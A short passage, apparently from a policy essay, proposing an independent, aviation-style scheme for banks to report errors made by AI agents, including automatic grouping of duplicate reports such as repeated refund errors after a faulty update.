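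A reporting scheme modeled on aviation's could find this pattern using only the vendor, the agent's version, the type of error and whether a check caught it. Banks wouldn't need to wait for a loss before reporting. An independent body would have to run the scheme, because a vendor has little reason to publicize its own errors and a bank may hesitate to report its errors to its supervisor. The scheme should also group identical reports automatically, because one faulty update could otherwise leave staff with 2,000 reports of the same refund error.
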